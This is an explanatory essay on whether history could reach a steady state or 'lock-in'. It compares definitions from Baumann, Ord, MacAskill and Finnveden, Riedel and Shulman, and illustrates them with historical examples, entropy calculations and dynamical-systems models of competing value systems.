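# Lock-in and steady states: will history reach an endpoint?

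## What is a steady state of history?

A steady state of history is a hypothetical condition in which the distribution of power and values in the world no longer changes in important ways. *How can we influence the long-term future?* (Baumann, 2019) describes human history as a continuous evolution in the relative power of different value systems and in the interactions between the agents who hold them. Baumann suggests that this evolution may at some point reach a steady state, which he calls the end of history, but he says it is unclear whether this will happen.

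If history reaches a steady state, the events before it may shape everything that follows. Otherwise, the effects of the same events may fade as later generations make different choices.

### Power, values and what it would take for them to stop

Here, a value system is a set of goals or moral views that guides how a group of agents uses its power. The agents can be people, churches, companies, states or, in some scenarios, machines.

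The religious history of Germany gives an ordinary example. In 1500 the rulers of the German lands were Catholic. Martin Luther's protest of 1517 started a movement with different views on salvation, the clergy and church property, and within forty years Lutheran princes governed much of the north. Lutheranism got its power from the position of the people who acted on it. A thousand Lutheran peasants under a Catholic bishop counted for less than one converted duke, because the duke controlled courts, taxes, soldiers and schools. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 made this explicit by letting the ruler of each territory choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism. Subjects who disliked the choice could sell their property and leave.

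Power moved between the confessions as rulers converted, armies won and lost, and heirs died. Technology also played a part. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the printing press and the spread of Protestantism as an example of how a new means of communication can change which ideologies spread easily.

Then the movement slowed. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 set the confession of most German territories to what it had been in 1624, and the arrangement lasted. When the elector of Saxony converted to Catholicism in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran. Someone looking only at the map might have thought this part of history had reached its steady state.

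The settlement of 1555 was not a steady state, for two reasons. First, Napoleon's wars broke up the Holy Roman Empire, on which the settlement depended. Second, the people living within the old boundaries changed their minds. Governments in both the Catholic and the Lutheran territories now guarantee a freedom of religion that the princes of either faith would have thought scandalous in 1555. This second kind of change, in the values that an agent, institution or society acts on, is called value drift.

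The distribution of power among value systems can shift because power passes from one group to another, or because a group keeps its power but changes what it values. A steady state requires both kinds of change to end. It also requires that no newcomer with different views can displace the existing powers, as secular liberalism largely displaced the confessional state. These conditions must hold for the whole world, since an army from an unsettled region can always invade a settled one.

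A lake is in a steady state when as much water flows out as flows in, even though the water in it keeps changing. Similarly, people in a steady state of history could still be born, trade, quarrel and write novels, while who held power, and to what ends, stayed the same. Much depends on the qualification "in important ways", which has no precise boundary. A rival church taking over the state would be an important change and one official succeeding another with the same views would not, but many cases fall in between.

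Baumann uses "lock-in" as another name for a steady state. Other writers use the word for an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, and their definitions vary. A steady state could be a singleton, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could also be a multipolar outcome, a lasting division of power among several centres with different values. Baumann also counts extinction as a steady state, since nobody would hold power afterwards.

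A steady state is different from technological maturity, Bostrom's term for the hypothetical point at which essentially every important possible technology is available. A world government might fix its values centuries before that point and go on inventing. A civilisation might also reach technological maturity while its members were still fighting over how to use the technology. Baumann likewise separates the distribution of power from technological capability. He notes that nobody can colonise space on a large scale today, whoever holds power, so the distribution of power does not determine how much the powerful can do.

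### Older meanings of the phrase

Philosophers wrote about "the end of history" long before anyone applied the phrase to the next million years. Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel, in *The Philosophy of History*, calls Europe "absolutely the end of History" and Asia its beginning. Hegel gave the lectures in the winter of 1830–31, and most of the text that Eduard Gans published in 1837 comes from the notes of people who attended. For Hegel, history is the growth of the consciousness of freedom: people in the ancient East knew that one person is free, the Greeks and Romans knew that some are, and the Germanic Christian peoples knew that all are. The end of history is the goal of this growth, and he finds it realised in the modern state, with its firm laws, its freedom of person and property, and its public offices open to every qualified citizen. Events continue after this goal is reached. Hegel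 thought that the liberal demand for government by individual wills kept any political order from settling, and he left that problem to the future. He also would not have counted a mere halt as the end of history. He believed, wrongly, that China had hardly changed since antiquity, and he placed it outside world history for that reason.

The phrase "the end of history" came into twentieth-century debate largely through Alexandre Kojève, who taught a Paris seminar on Hegel in the 1930s and who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)*, read Hegel through Marx and Heidegger. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama (1989) took it up in *Have we reached the end of history?*, as communism was failing. He suggested that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final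 form of government. He meant a victory mainly of ideas, so continuing wars and crises would not refute him. His claim is about which form of government has no serious rival left, and neither it nor Baumann's steady state implies the other. In a world made up entirely of liberal democracies, every election would still move power from one set of values to another, and a steady state could be a tyranny or an empty planet.

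John Stuart Mill (1848), in *The Principles of Political Economy*, describes an economic endpoint, a stationary state in which capital and population have stopped growing. He thought the richest countries were always close to it, and would reach it very soon if inventors stopped improving production and investors stopped sending surplus capital abroad. Earlier economists dreaded this state, and Adam Smith assumed that most people in it would live in hardship. Mill rather liked it, because he expected that with population under restraint and property better distributed, people would have more leisure and spend less of their lives struggling to get ahead of one another. He insisted that moral and social progress would have as much scope as ever, and that industry could keep improving too, which would shorten working hours. In Baumann's steady state, by contrast, the economy could grow for ages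 in the service of values that never change.

### Five answers

Whether history will reach a steady state in Baumann's sense depends on what intelligent life does over very long periods. Life on Earth could last for millions of years, and life in space plausibly for trillions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list five claims about what might happen in that time. In the table below, the middle column applies Baumann's question to each claim, and the last column follows their own grouping of the claims.

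| Claim | Would power and values stop changing? | Is the outcome open today? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Humanity almost certainly goes extinct within a million years. | Yes, because nobody is left to hold either. | No |
| B. Darwinian pressures spread intelligent life among the stars and push it rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness. | Only if that maximum stays in one place. | No |
| C. Moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one specific "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. | Values would. | No |
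| D. At no point can anyone predict what intelligent beings will choose to do in the following 1,000 years. | No | Yes, and it stays open. |
| E. People can stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes. | They could. | Yes, but it could close relatively soon. |

Under Claim B, some groups outgrow others, even if nobody chooses this outcome. Groups whose values lead them to make more descendants, or more copies of themselves, form a larger share of each later generation, and groups that spend their resources on other things form a smaller one. The result may not be a steady state, because the fittest way to live depends on what competitors are doing, and they adapt too.

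If Claim C is true, the contest would end in agreement. Everyone who thought for long enough would arrive at the same goal and use power for the same purpose, so it would hardly matter which of them held it.

According to claim D, no future observer, however well informed, will ever be able to predict the next thousand years. This is stronger than the claim that the year 3000 is unpredictable now, which hardly anyone disputes. A single predictable millennium at any time in the future would refute claim D. It is the only one of the five claims that rules out a steady state altogether.

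Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base their argument for claim E on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think people could use AGI to build institutions that keep to a set of values for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. Their examples of such values include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, and a rule that civilisation always makes its decisions democratically. The democratic example complicates any simple idea of a steady state. A permanent guarantee of voting would fix the procedure but not the results, so people could disagree about whether that world was settled or as open as ever, depending on which changes they thought important.

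A, B and C are forecasts, while E is a claim about what people could do if they wanted to, so the probabilities of the five claims need not add up to one. A civilisation might have the means to stabilise itself, never use them, and die out, in which case E and A would both be true. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this, and say that they are arguing about feasibility and only touch on likelihood. They consider D unlikely, but grant that one could reasonably argue for any of the endpoints in A, B and C as the probable one. Their position is fairly modest, since they deny that the long-run future must stay unpredictable but leave open whether anyone will make it predictable.

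The EA Forum's *Long-term future* summarises an older list, also by Bostrom, of four possible futures: premature extinction, a plateau beyond which technology cannot advance, recurrent collapse, and a "posthuman" era in which people differ greatly from those alive now in their minds, bodies or lifespans. Apart from extinction, these are levels of development, and they leave mostly open what values people would hold. A civilisation on a technological plateau, for example, might be in perfect agreement or at war.

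Recurrent collapse reveals a gap in the five claims. A civilisation that repeatedly rose and fell in much the same way would never reach a steady state, but its future would not be unpredictable in the sense of claim D. Baumann mentions a loop of this general kind in a footnote. He finds it less plausible than a steady state and ignores it for simplicity, without giving an argument.

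## How can lock-in be defined?

Writers would disagree about whether a civilisation caught in an endless loop of rise and collapse is locked in, because they define lock-in differently. Some define it by what people can still change, others by what will last or by how much a well-informed observer could predict.

### The definitions

The philosopher Toby Ord introduces the term "lock-in" in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, while discussing dystopias from which a civilisation cannot recover. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes him as saying that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* applies a stricter version of the idea to values alone, defining value lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth "can no longer be altered".

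The physicist Jess Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, defines lock-in starting from a singleton. If the agency in charge is an AGI whose values do not change over time, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that comes from Earth. Riedel mainly asks whether this is technically possible, and he argues that an AGI with stable goals could fix those goals permanently.

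On the simplest definition, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill used a definition of this kind in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where value lock-in is an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define "very stable" by persistence, but they define lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. They consider a feature of humanity's long-term future locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, but much less afterwards, when far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

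They are especially concerned with what they call global value lock-in. This happens at a particular time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. If the Peace of Augsburg had limited every ruler on Earth to its two options for ten million years, that would have been a global value lock-in, even if rulers had kept converting between them.

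This definition must specify whose uncertainty counts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use what they call a pseudo-objective probability, rather than the uncertainty of ordinary people, which would let a historian cause a lock-in by finding a letter in an archive. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course but must still treat some things as random, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born.

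Suppose that, as far as anyone alive can tell, a new world government has a 50% chance of lasting a million years. If its survival depends on accidents that nobody could foresee, the observer would also say 50%. If it depends on whether the constitution contains a fatal flaw that nobody has looked for, the observer would know whether the flaw exists and would give a figure close to 0 or 100%. In the second case, people can sensibly say that the government is 50% likely to be very stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman chose their kind of probability partly to allow such statements.

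MacAskill has since moved away from the word. In an essay for a research organisation, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows. But he thinks it amounts to a large quantity of predictable path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise, and he would rather talk about that directly. He is answering people who think that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods, with human extinction as the only exception. To answer them he needs effects that meet three conditions:

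1. The effects could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
2. They should be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that this is long.
3. They should change how good one expects future civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

MacAskill calls the combination "persistent path-dependence". In a footnote to his Forethought essay, he gives his other reason for changing the term. He found while writing drafts that "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion, and he thinks the word can lead people to underestimate how much they could affect the future.

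### Six test cases

The table applies these definitions to six imagined worlds. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording, since the writers did not assess each case themselves. The last two columns assume that the outcome was open beforehand and that it makes the future better or worse.

| Case | Almost impossible to change | Singleton with stable values | Very likely to last very long | Large fall in uncertainty | Persistent path-dependence |
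|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ruler who could change course but never will | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An endless boom-and-bust cycle | Only if nobody can end it | No | The cycle, but none of its phases | Yes | Yes |
| A hegemon whose regime keeps changing | No | No | The hegemony, but not the regime | Yes, if the choice of hegemon narrows the long-run outcome | Yes |
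| Settlers who disperse beyond coordination | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reflective society that stays open to argument | No | Only if it is a singleton and never changes its mind | Yes, if it is unlikely to change its mind | Yes, if it is unlikely to change its mind | Yes, if it is unlikely to change its mind |

Ord's definition requires that the world be almost impossible to change, so it excludes a world that a ruler could reform tomorrow, even if it is certain that the ruler never will. MacAskill thinks that cases like this, where people have the power to change society but never will, are among the central ones the term should cover.

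Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the related objection that Ord's definition requires deciding who has which options. They find this hard for beings created to dislike certain changes. For example, the ruler's army might consist of machines built to dislike reform. Nothing physically stops them from laying down their weapons, but they will never want to, so it is unclear whether this world counts as almost impossible to change.

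Ord could reply that he always meant his definition to cover people who are able to change their world but don't want to. One of the unrecoverable dystopias in *The Precipice* is a world that its inhabitants want, because they are misguided about what they could have had instead. Presumably they could change it if they wished to. This reply deals with the case of the ruler, but only if "almost impossible" means something close to "very unlikely". Ord's definition is then similar to those of his critics.

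The reflective society is a better case for Ord's definition. Its members have thought about their values for centuries and would still change them if they heard a good enough argument, so it seems less locked in than a society on which one person has rashly imposed a first guess. Yet if both are equally unlikely to change, uncertainty may have fallen by the same amount in both. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that its definition does not separate these two cases. Ord's separates them easily, because only the members of the reflective society can change it.

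Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly address this problem by specifying what a feature is stable against. The reflective society could be stable against coups, accidents and forgetfulness, but not against a good argument. They think it might well be good to build institutions that are stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. So people who use their definition can still describe the difference, but not with the word "lock-in" alone.

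The choice of definition also matters for policy. In a footnote, Ord suggests a principle of locking in the minimisation of lock-in. On his own definition, this means keeping as many options open as possible. On the other definition, it would mean keeping the future hard to predict, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that for its own sake. For example, if a wise society will predictably never bring back slavery, few people would want it to be less predictable.

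Riedel's definition fails on more of the cases than any other because it requires a singleton. Extinction leaves no singleton, the dispersing settlers make one impossible, and two rival powers bound by a permanent treaty would not be one. He could reply that he was asking whether lock-in is possible at all, and that one clear example is enough to show it is. *AGI and Lock-in*, which he later wrote with Finnveden and Shulman, drops the singleton from the definition. They still assumed something like it in their argument that stability is feasible, but said that stability might not require it.

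The difficulty with the persistence definition is deciding what counts as the same state. Forethought gives the example of a "common-sense utopia" that lasts for thousands of years. If society is described coarsely enough, the utopia is in the same state throughout and so counts as locked in, although intuitively it is not. The boom-and-bust cycle does not count under a very fine description, because every boom ends. A defender can say that a society only has to stay within some range of states. The cycle then counts as lock-in, but so would almost any society if the range were wide enough.

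The persistence definition also has no condition about the past. People will probably dislike pain for as long as there are people, so the definition counts this as lock-in, even though no event locked it in. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* excludes this case because it requires that notable uncertainty was removed, and here there was never any.

The example of the hegemon illustrates the opposite mistake, where something is settled although little persists. MacAskill considers what would happen if either the United States or China became the dominant world power after the creation of aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that pursues the goals its makers intended. He expects that either regime might change dramatically over time. Its condition thousands of years later could still depend on which country won, just as two languages with a common ancestor can keep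 diverging until neither resembles it.

Under MacAskill's definition, whether something counts as persistent path-dependence depends partly on ethics. Two people could agree on every fact about the dispersing settlers and still disagree about whether their case qualifies, because one expects scattered civilisations to be worse and the other expects no difference. This is reasonable for his purpose, because he wants to know whether people today can make the distant future better, and an effect that leaves its expected value unchanged is irrelevant to that. The definition is less convenient for anyone who only wants to describe how history might end.

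Extinction is less simple than the table suggests, because it would lock in the absence of humans but might not lock in the absence of civilisation. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if all life on Earth ended, or high intelligence never evolved again, he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. Both figures are rough personal estimates.

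### How much uncertainty has to go?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give no figure for "notable" uncertainty or for a "significant" reduction. As MacAskill points out, this leaves no sharp boundary between lock-in and other kinds of path dependence.

An invented example, which none of these writers uses, shows the problem. Suppose that a world has four possible long-run outcomes, and that the well-informed observer gives each of them a probability of 25%. A standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which is

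H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. Four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one is true.

Then one side wins a great war, and the probabilities become 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%. The four terms of the sum are now about 0.137, 0.216, 0.152 and 0.113, for a total of about 0.62 bits. More than two thirds of the uncertainty is gone, and many people would call this a lock-in.

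But *AGI and Lock-in* also requires the set of possibilities with non-trivial probabilities to become much smaller. Whether the war counts as a lock-in therefore depends on the cut-off for "non-trivial", which nobody has chosen. All four possibilities remain if the cut-off is 1%, two remain if it is 4%, and one remains if it is 10%.

It is even harder to find a threshold if the change is slow. Suppose there is no war, and the leading outcome gains ground over three centuries while the others lose it:

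| Year | Probabilities of the four outcomes | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 bits |
| 100 | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.92 bits |
| 200 | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits |
| 300 | 90%, 5%, 3%, 2% | 0.62 bits |

The drop is largest in the last century, but there is no year in which the future closes.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a real lock-in might happen gradually. A dominant group could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for a few hundred years. It would not have to decide at the start which values to preserve. Over centuries of reflection, its members might become more and more confident in their views, until they were very unlikely to change them much. Their values would then be highly stable, even though there was no sharp point at which they became locked in.

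MacAskill describes leaders who secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. He concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He thinks even the founders of the United States could turn out to have shaped the very long run. This would happen if their constitution's liberal values lasted until the country won a race to superintelligence, and AGI-enforced institutions then preserved those values. Someone looking back could date the lock-in to the writing of the constitution, the race, or the day the new institutions began to work. The well-informed observer would probably not have given this outcome a high probability in 1787, which favours a later date, but the observer's probability could have been rising for centuries by then.

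A large fall in uncertainty also doesn't guarantee the expected outcome. If the observer's 90% estimate is accurate, one in ten such worlds will end up with a different outcome, and uncertainty may rise again before that happens.

Entropy also doesn't measure how much the outcomes differ. If the four outcomes were four possible flags for the same world government, hardly anyone would care about losing 1.38 bits of uncertainty. For this reason, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply the term "lock-in" only to features that are at least somewhat important. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century. This is also a fall in uncertainty, and he can state it without deciding whether it counts as lock-in.

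### Settled and still moving

Baumann treats "lock-in" and "steady state" as the same thing. So does the economist Robin Hanson (2022) in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, who uses "value lock-in" to mean a future time at which the values that control actions stop changing. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, the two terms differ. A steady state is a condition that no longer changes in important ways, while a lock-in occurs when an outcome is settled, though the outcome itself may still be a long way off.

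Rain that falls just west of the Continental Divide in Montana will probably reach the Pacific if it reaches any sea, and rain that falls just east of it will probably reach the Atlantic. Its landing removes most of the uncertainty about where the water will end up, though the water still has weeks to travel. Similarly, the victory of one hegemon could settle much about the year one million, even while institutions and borders keep changing for most of the time until then.

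Some locked-in worlds never reach a steady state. One example is a world that cycles endlessly between boom and bust. Another is a world whose rulers keep converting between two permitted religions. The range of values is fixed, but power moves from one religion to the other with every conversion.

A steady state can also occur without a lock-in. If moral reflection reliably leads to one goal, the well-informed observer would have expected values to settle there from the beginning, so no event would have reduced the uncertainty much. The same is true if human extinction within a million years has always been almost certain. In both cases history has an endpoint, but people's earlier choices do little to determine it.

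The distinction between lock-in and a steady state matters to anyone who hopes to influence the long-run future. If both occur, most of the opportunity may be gone by the time of the lock-in, even if the steady state is thousands of years away.

### Feature, duration and viewpoint

The claim that democracy might become locked in is ambiguous, because it could refer to elections, the survival of particular rights, or the policies that voters choose. Elections could be locked in while policies remained open to change.

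The claim also needs a duration. Hanson objects to talk of values lasting forever, because even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define permanent global value lock-in as lasting until the civilisation ends, but they also count a lock-in that ends sooner if it survives for millions of years or more and makes a large difference to how good the long-run future is. One of their examples ends when a civilisation from Earth meets aliens after a billion years. Hanson's objection therefore applies to the word "forever" but not to most of what they mean by lock-in.

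Finally, the probabilities may depend on who judges them. Suppose one person becomes dictator of the world. The dictator's subjects may think almost anything could happen, because they do not know the dictator's plans. The dictator may also feel free to do anything. But an observer who had seen thousands of world dictators might know that nearly all of them entrench themselves, and might regard the outcome as almost settled. MacAskill is less certain. He says a dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on what to do with it, so the range of futures could in principle stay open. But he thinks a dictator may well want to keep power indefinitely, and that one who never has to hear an opposing view is less likely to reflect.

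## What forms could a steady state take?

A steady state could take forms other than a permanent dictatorship. *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism* (Baumann, 2020) works out the others with a model from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time according to a rule. Nobody knows the rule that history follows, if there is one, so the model cannot forecast anything, but it can show which endpoints are possible and how history might go on without reaching any of them.

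### The world in three quantities

Baumann describes the state of the world at a given time as s = (p, c, a).

- p is the list of shares of power that the different value systems hold. The shares add up to 1. If Catholics had 60% of the power in some territory and Lutherans 40%, p would be (0.6, 0.4).
- c is the degree of cooperation, from 0 to 1. At 0 everyone acts purely out of self-interest, and at 1 all agents pursue a perfect compromise between their values.
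- a is technological capability, also from 0 to 1. At 0 there is no technology at all, and at 1 every physically possible technology is available or easily could be.

Single numbers for c and a are crude, since a civilisation can be good at medicine and bad at rockets. Baumann notes that a list of numbers could replace either one.

A rule f then gives the change from one moment to the next:

s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t))

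The rule takes the present state of the world and adds the changes that invention, value drift and shifts of influence cause during the next step. Someone who knew f and the present state could repeat the step a million times and see where the world ends up.

In the model, a steady state is a fixed point, a state in which f is zero, so a world in that state stays there. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system moves towards from many starting points. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. Similarly, the land in Montana west of the Continental Divide is in the Pacific's drainage basin because rain that falls there drains towards the Pacific.

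A fixed point need not be an attractor. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back if someone nudges it. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl stays there only until the first nudge, then rolls away for good. Two equally strong empires might be similarly unstable if any small advantage helped one of them gain a larger one.

### A first illustration: two rates of growth

Here is an invented example with two value systems. Builders reinvest most of what they earn, and their power grows at 2% a year. Contemplatives spend more of their time on prayer and music, and their power grows at 1%. Both rates are continuous, and the Builders start with 10% of all power. After t years their share is

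p = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.01t))

where 9 is the ratio of Contemplative to Builder power at the start, and 0.01 is the difference between the growth rates.

| Year | Builders' share of power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 220 | 50% |
| 400 | 86% |
| 680 | 99% |

The Contemplatives never lose power in absolute terms. By the year 680 they are nearly nine hundred times as powerful as they were at the start, but they have very little power relative to others.

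In this example, the Builders' share, p, changes by about 0.01 × p × (1 − p) each year. The change is about 0.09 percentage points in the first year, 0.25 when the two sides are equal, and 0.01 when the Builders have 99%. It is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so those are the two fixed points.

The state in which the Builders hold all power is an attractor, and the world moves toward it from any starting share above zero. The state in which they hold none is also a fixed point, because without Builders there is nobody whose power could grow. It is not an attractor, though, because if one millionth of all power passed to a few converts, their successors would hold half of it after about 1,380 years.

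The Builders never quite reach 100%, so when to call this world steady is a matter of judgment. The example also assumes that nobody reacts. Real Contemplatives might copy, tax or fight the Builders, and whether such competition would ever end is a separate question.

### The fixed points

Baumann finds fixed points of several types, which differ in who has power and how well the powerful get on.

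| Endpoint | Power | Cooperation | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One value system has all of it | Makes no difference | Any level above 0 |
| Cooperative multipolar outcome | Several value systems share it | 1 | Any level above 0 |
| Uncooperative multipolar outcome | Several value systems share it | Below 1 | Any level above 0 |
| Extinction | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | 0 |

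Each value system corresponds to a possible singleton. That singleton is a steady state only if those in power can keep their goals the same, which Baumann says may not be easy. Some value systems also rule out their own permanence, because their holders dislike fixed goals or value change for its own sake. For example, a movement for perpetual moral revolution would not create a steady state by taking over the world.

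Baumann's singleton differs slightly from Bostrom's. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires an agency that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, even if its citizens disagreed about nearly everything. That republic could look like a world of divided power in Baumann's list of shares, with each party's share rising and falling at elections.

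A fully cooperative multipolar outcome is a special case, which Baumann treats as "in many ways equivalent to a singleton with compromise values". To see why, suppose two powers each own half of a planet's plains and half of its hills. One wants as many orchards as possible and the other as many observatories. Half the plains can hold 100 orchards or 20 good observatories, and half the hills can hold 20 orchards or 100 good observatories. If each power uses only its own land, the planet gets 120 orchards and 120 observatories. If they trade land so that the first has all the plains and the second has all the hills, it gets 200 of each.

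A single ruler who cared equally about orchards and observatories would have arranged the planet in the same way as two governments that had made a deal, so an outside observer could not tell which had happened. Bostrom goes further and counts some worlds as singletons even though nobody has set up a world government. He would use the term if all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another.

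The qualifier "in many ways" is still needed because shares of power can change. If the orchard planters' share grew from half to 80%, they could demand better terms and might get them, whereas a ruler who simply values both things has nobody to renegotiate with. So the cooperative outcome is steady only if the shares of power stay the same, or if the two sides can bind themselves to the old terms even if the shares change.

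If c is below 1, the powers leave some of these gains unclaimed, and they may do much worse. Two blocs could each spend a third of their income on weapons for a million years because neither can win and neither trusts the other to disarm. Everyone might prefer a treaty, but the standoff would still be a fixed point. The blocs could even fight regularly, as long as the fighting never changed the balance of power.

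Extinction fits the model a little awkwardly because the shares in p must add up to 1 even when nobody is left to hold them. Baumann therefore says that the other quantities no longer matter once a is 0. Extinction would also not be a fixed point if another species later built a civilisation, a possibility that MacAskill takes seriously.

The last column of the table allows for stagnation. A civilisation might stop inventing at any level of technology, and Baumann calls this a plateau if it happens before technological maturity (a = 1). He thinks civilisation could quite possibly get stuck at a local optimum, depending on how hard it is to innovate and what people gain by trying. In principle, any level of technology can be combined with any distribution of power and any degree of cooperation. A world church that bans research, feuding kingdoms with steam engines, and a peaceful federation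 with every possible machine could all be steady states.

### A second illustration: power that goes round

In 2019, Baumann set cycles aside in a footnote of *How can we influence the long-term future?*. A year later, he still called fixed points the simplest and most plausible attractors, but saw no strong argument against a civilisation ending up in some kind of cycle. He thinks values could plausibly oscillate, but technology is less likely to because it mostly advances unless there is a catastrophe, although the Dark Ages are something of a precedent.

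In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gives a further reason to doubt that technology could cycle endlessly as civilisations collapse and recover. Whatever causes the collapses must be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including the lucky and the well-prepared ones, because otherwise one would eventually escape the pattern. It must also never be strong enough to kill everyone. Bostrom concludes that the cycle would need a carefully calibrated mechanism to keep civilisation within a narrow range. This argument does not apply to cycles in values, because old values can come back into fashion without any physical rebuilding.

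Rock-paper-scissors is a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose three value systems, A, B and C, start with 50%, 30% and 20% of the power. A wins converts and territory from B, B from C, and C from A. The growth rate of each share is proportional to the share of the system it beats minus the share of the system that beats it.

At first A is strong, and B, which A feeds on, shrinks quickly. This helps C, because only B was holding C back, and C has plenty of A to feed on. C takes the lead. But B now has more C to feed on and less A holding it back, so B recovers and overtakes C, and then A begins to feed on B again.

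| Point in the cycle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| One third of the way round | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Two thirds of the way round | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Back at the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |

This goes on forever, with each share moving between about 18% and 52%. The only fixed point with all three present is at a third each, but the shares circle around it without reaching it.

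*Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) explains why the path closes on itself. When the loser loses exactly what the winner gains, the product of the three shares never changes. Here it stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. If an accident moved the shares to 60%, 30% and 10%, the product would drop to 0.018, and each share would then swing between about 9% and 67%, with nothing to bring back the old cycle.

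So this cycle is not an attractor. A limit cycle is a repeating path isolated from other repeating paths, and a stable one draws in the paths near it. In a pendulum clock, for example, the mechanism gradually returns the pendulum to its usual swing after a small extra push. For history to end up in a limit cycle, power would have to return to the same sequence of changes even after a war or a plague disturbed it.

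Small changes to the payoffs in a rock-paper-scissors game produce very different long-run outcomes. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (Toupo and Strogatz, 2015) describes two outcomes when individuals don't spontaneously switch types. If winners gain more than losers lose, each type's share of the population spirals in to a third, a multipolar steady state. If losers lose more than winners gain, the swings grow until each type in turn almost takes over the population and then almost dies out.

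A true limit cycle can appear if some individuals also switch types at random, as a few people in any generation leave their parents' faith. In one of Mobilia's examples, where the loser of each encounter loses 1.225 times what the winner gains, this happens only if the switching rate is below 0.0125. At a rate of 0.01, the shares settle into a regular cycle that repeats about every ten units of time. At 0.02, the swings die down and each type ends up with a third. If value systems behave similarly, a modest change in how often people convert could decide whether history ends in a permanent balance or an endless cycle.

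More complicated games allow a strange attractor, a set of states with endlessly fine structure. Motion on most strange attractors is chaotic, meaning it never exactly repeats and two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. Weather is the usual comparison. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oxford on a given day next year, but the temperature will not be 80 degrees Celsius. A history of this kind would be unpredictable in detail but would always stay within certain limits.

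Three competitors whose shares change smoothly are too few for chaos. Any two shares determine the third, so the system's path lies on a flat surface, and paths there that cannot cross have little room to tangle. This restriction disappears with more competitors. In *Heteroclinic Chaos, Chaotic Itinerancy and Neutral Attractors in Symmetrical Replicator Equations*, Hashimoto and Ikegami report chaos in a numerical study of seven competing types with mutation, far fewer than the number of value systems in history.

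Power keeps changing hands in both a limit cycle and a strange attractor, so neither is a steady state in the ordinary sense. The exception is a cycle whose changes are too small for anyone to call important.

### Histories that never settle

The world might also never approach an attractor of any useful kind. Value systems might replace one another indefinitely without any pattern. It is unclear whether this could continue for millions of years or whether a drifting world would, given enough time, enter a state it cannot leave.

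A less obvious possibility is that change keeps slowing down but never stops. Baumann mentions in a footnote that the rate of change might fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time that has passed. One might expect such a world to settle eventually. To see why it need not, take an invented value system whose share of power after t years is

0.5 + 0.4 × sin(ln t)

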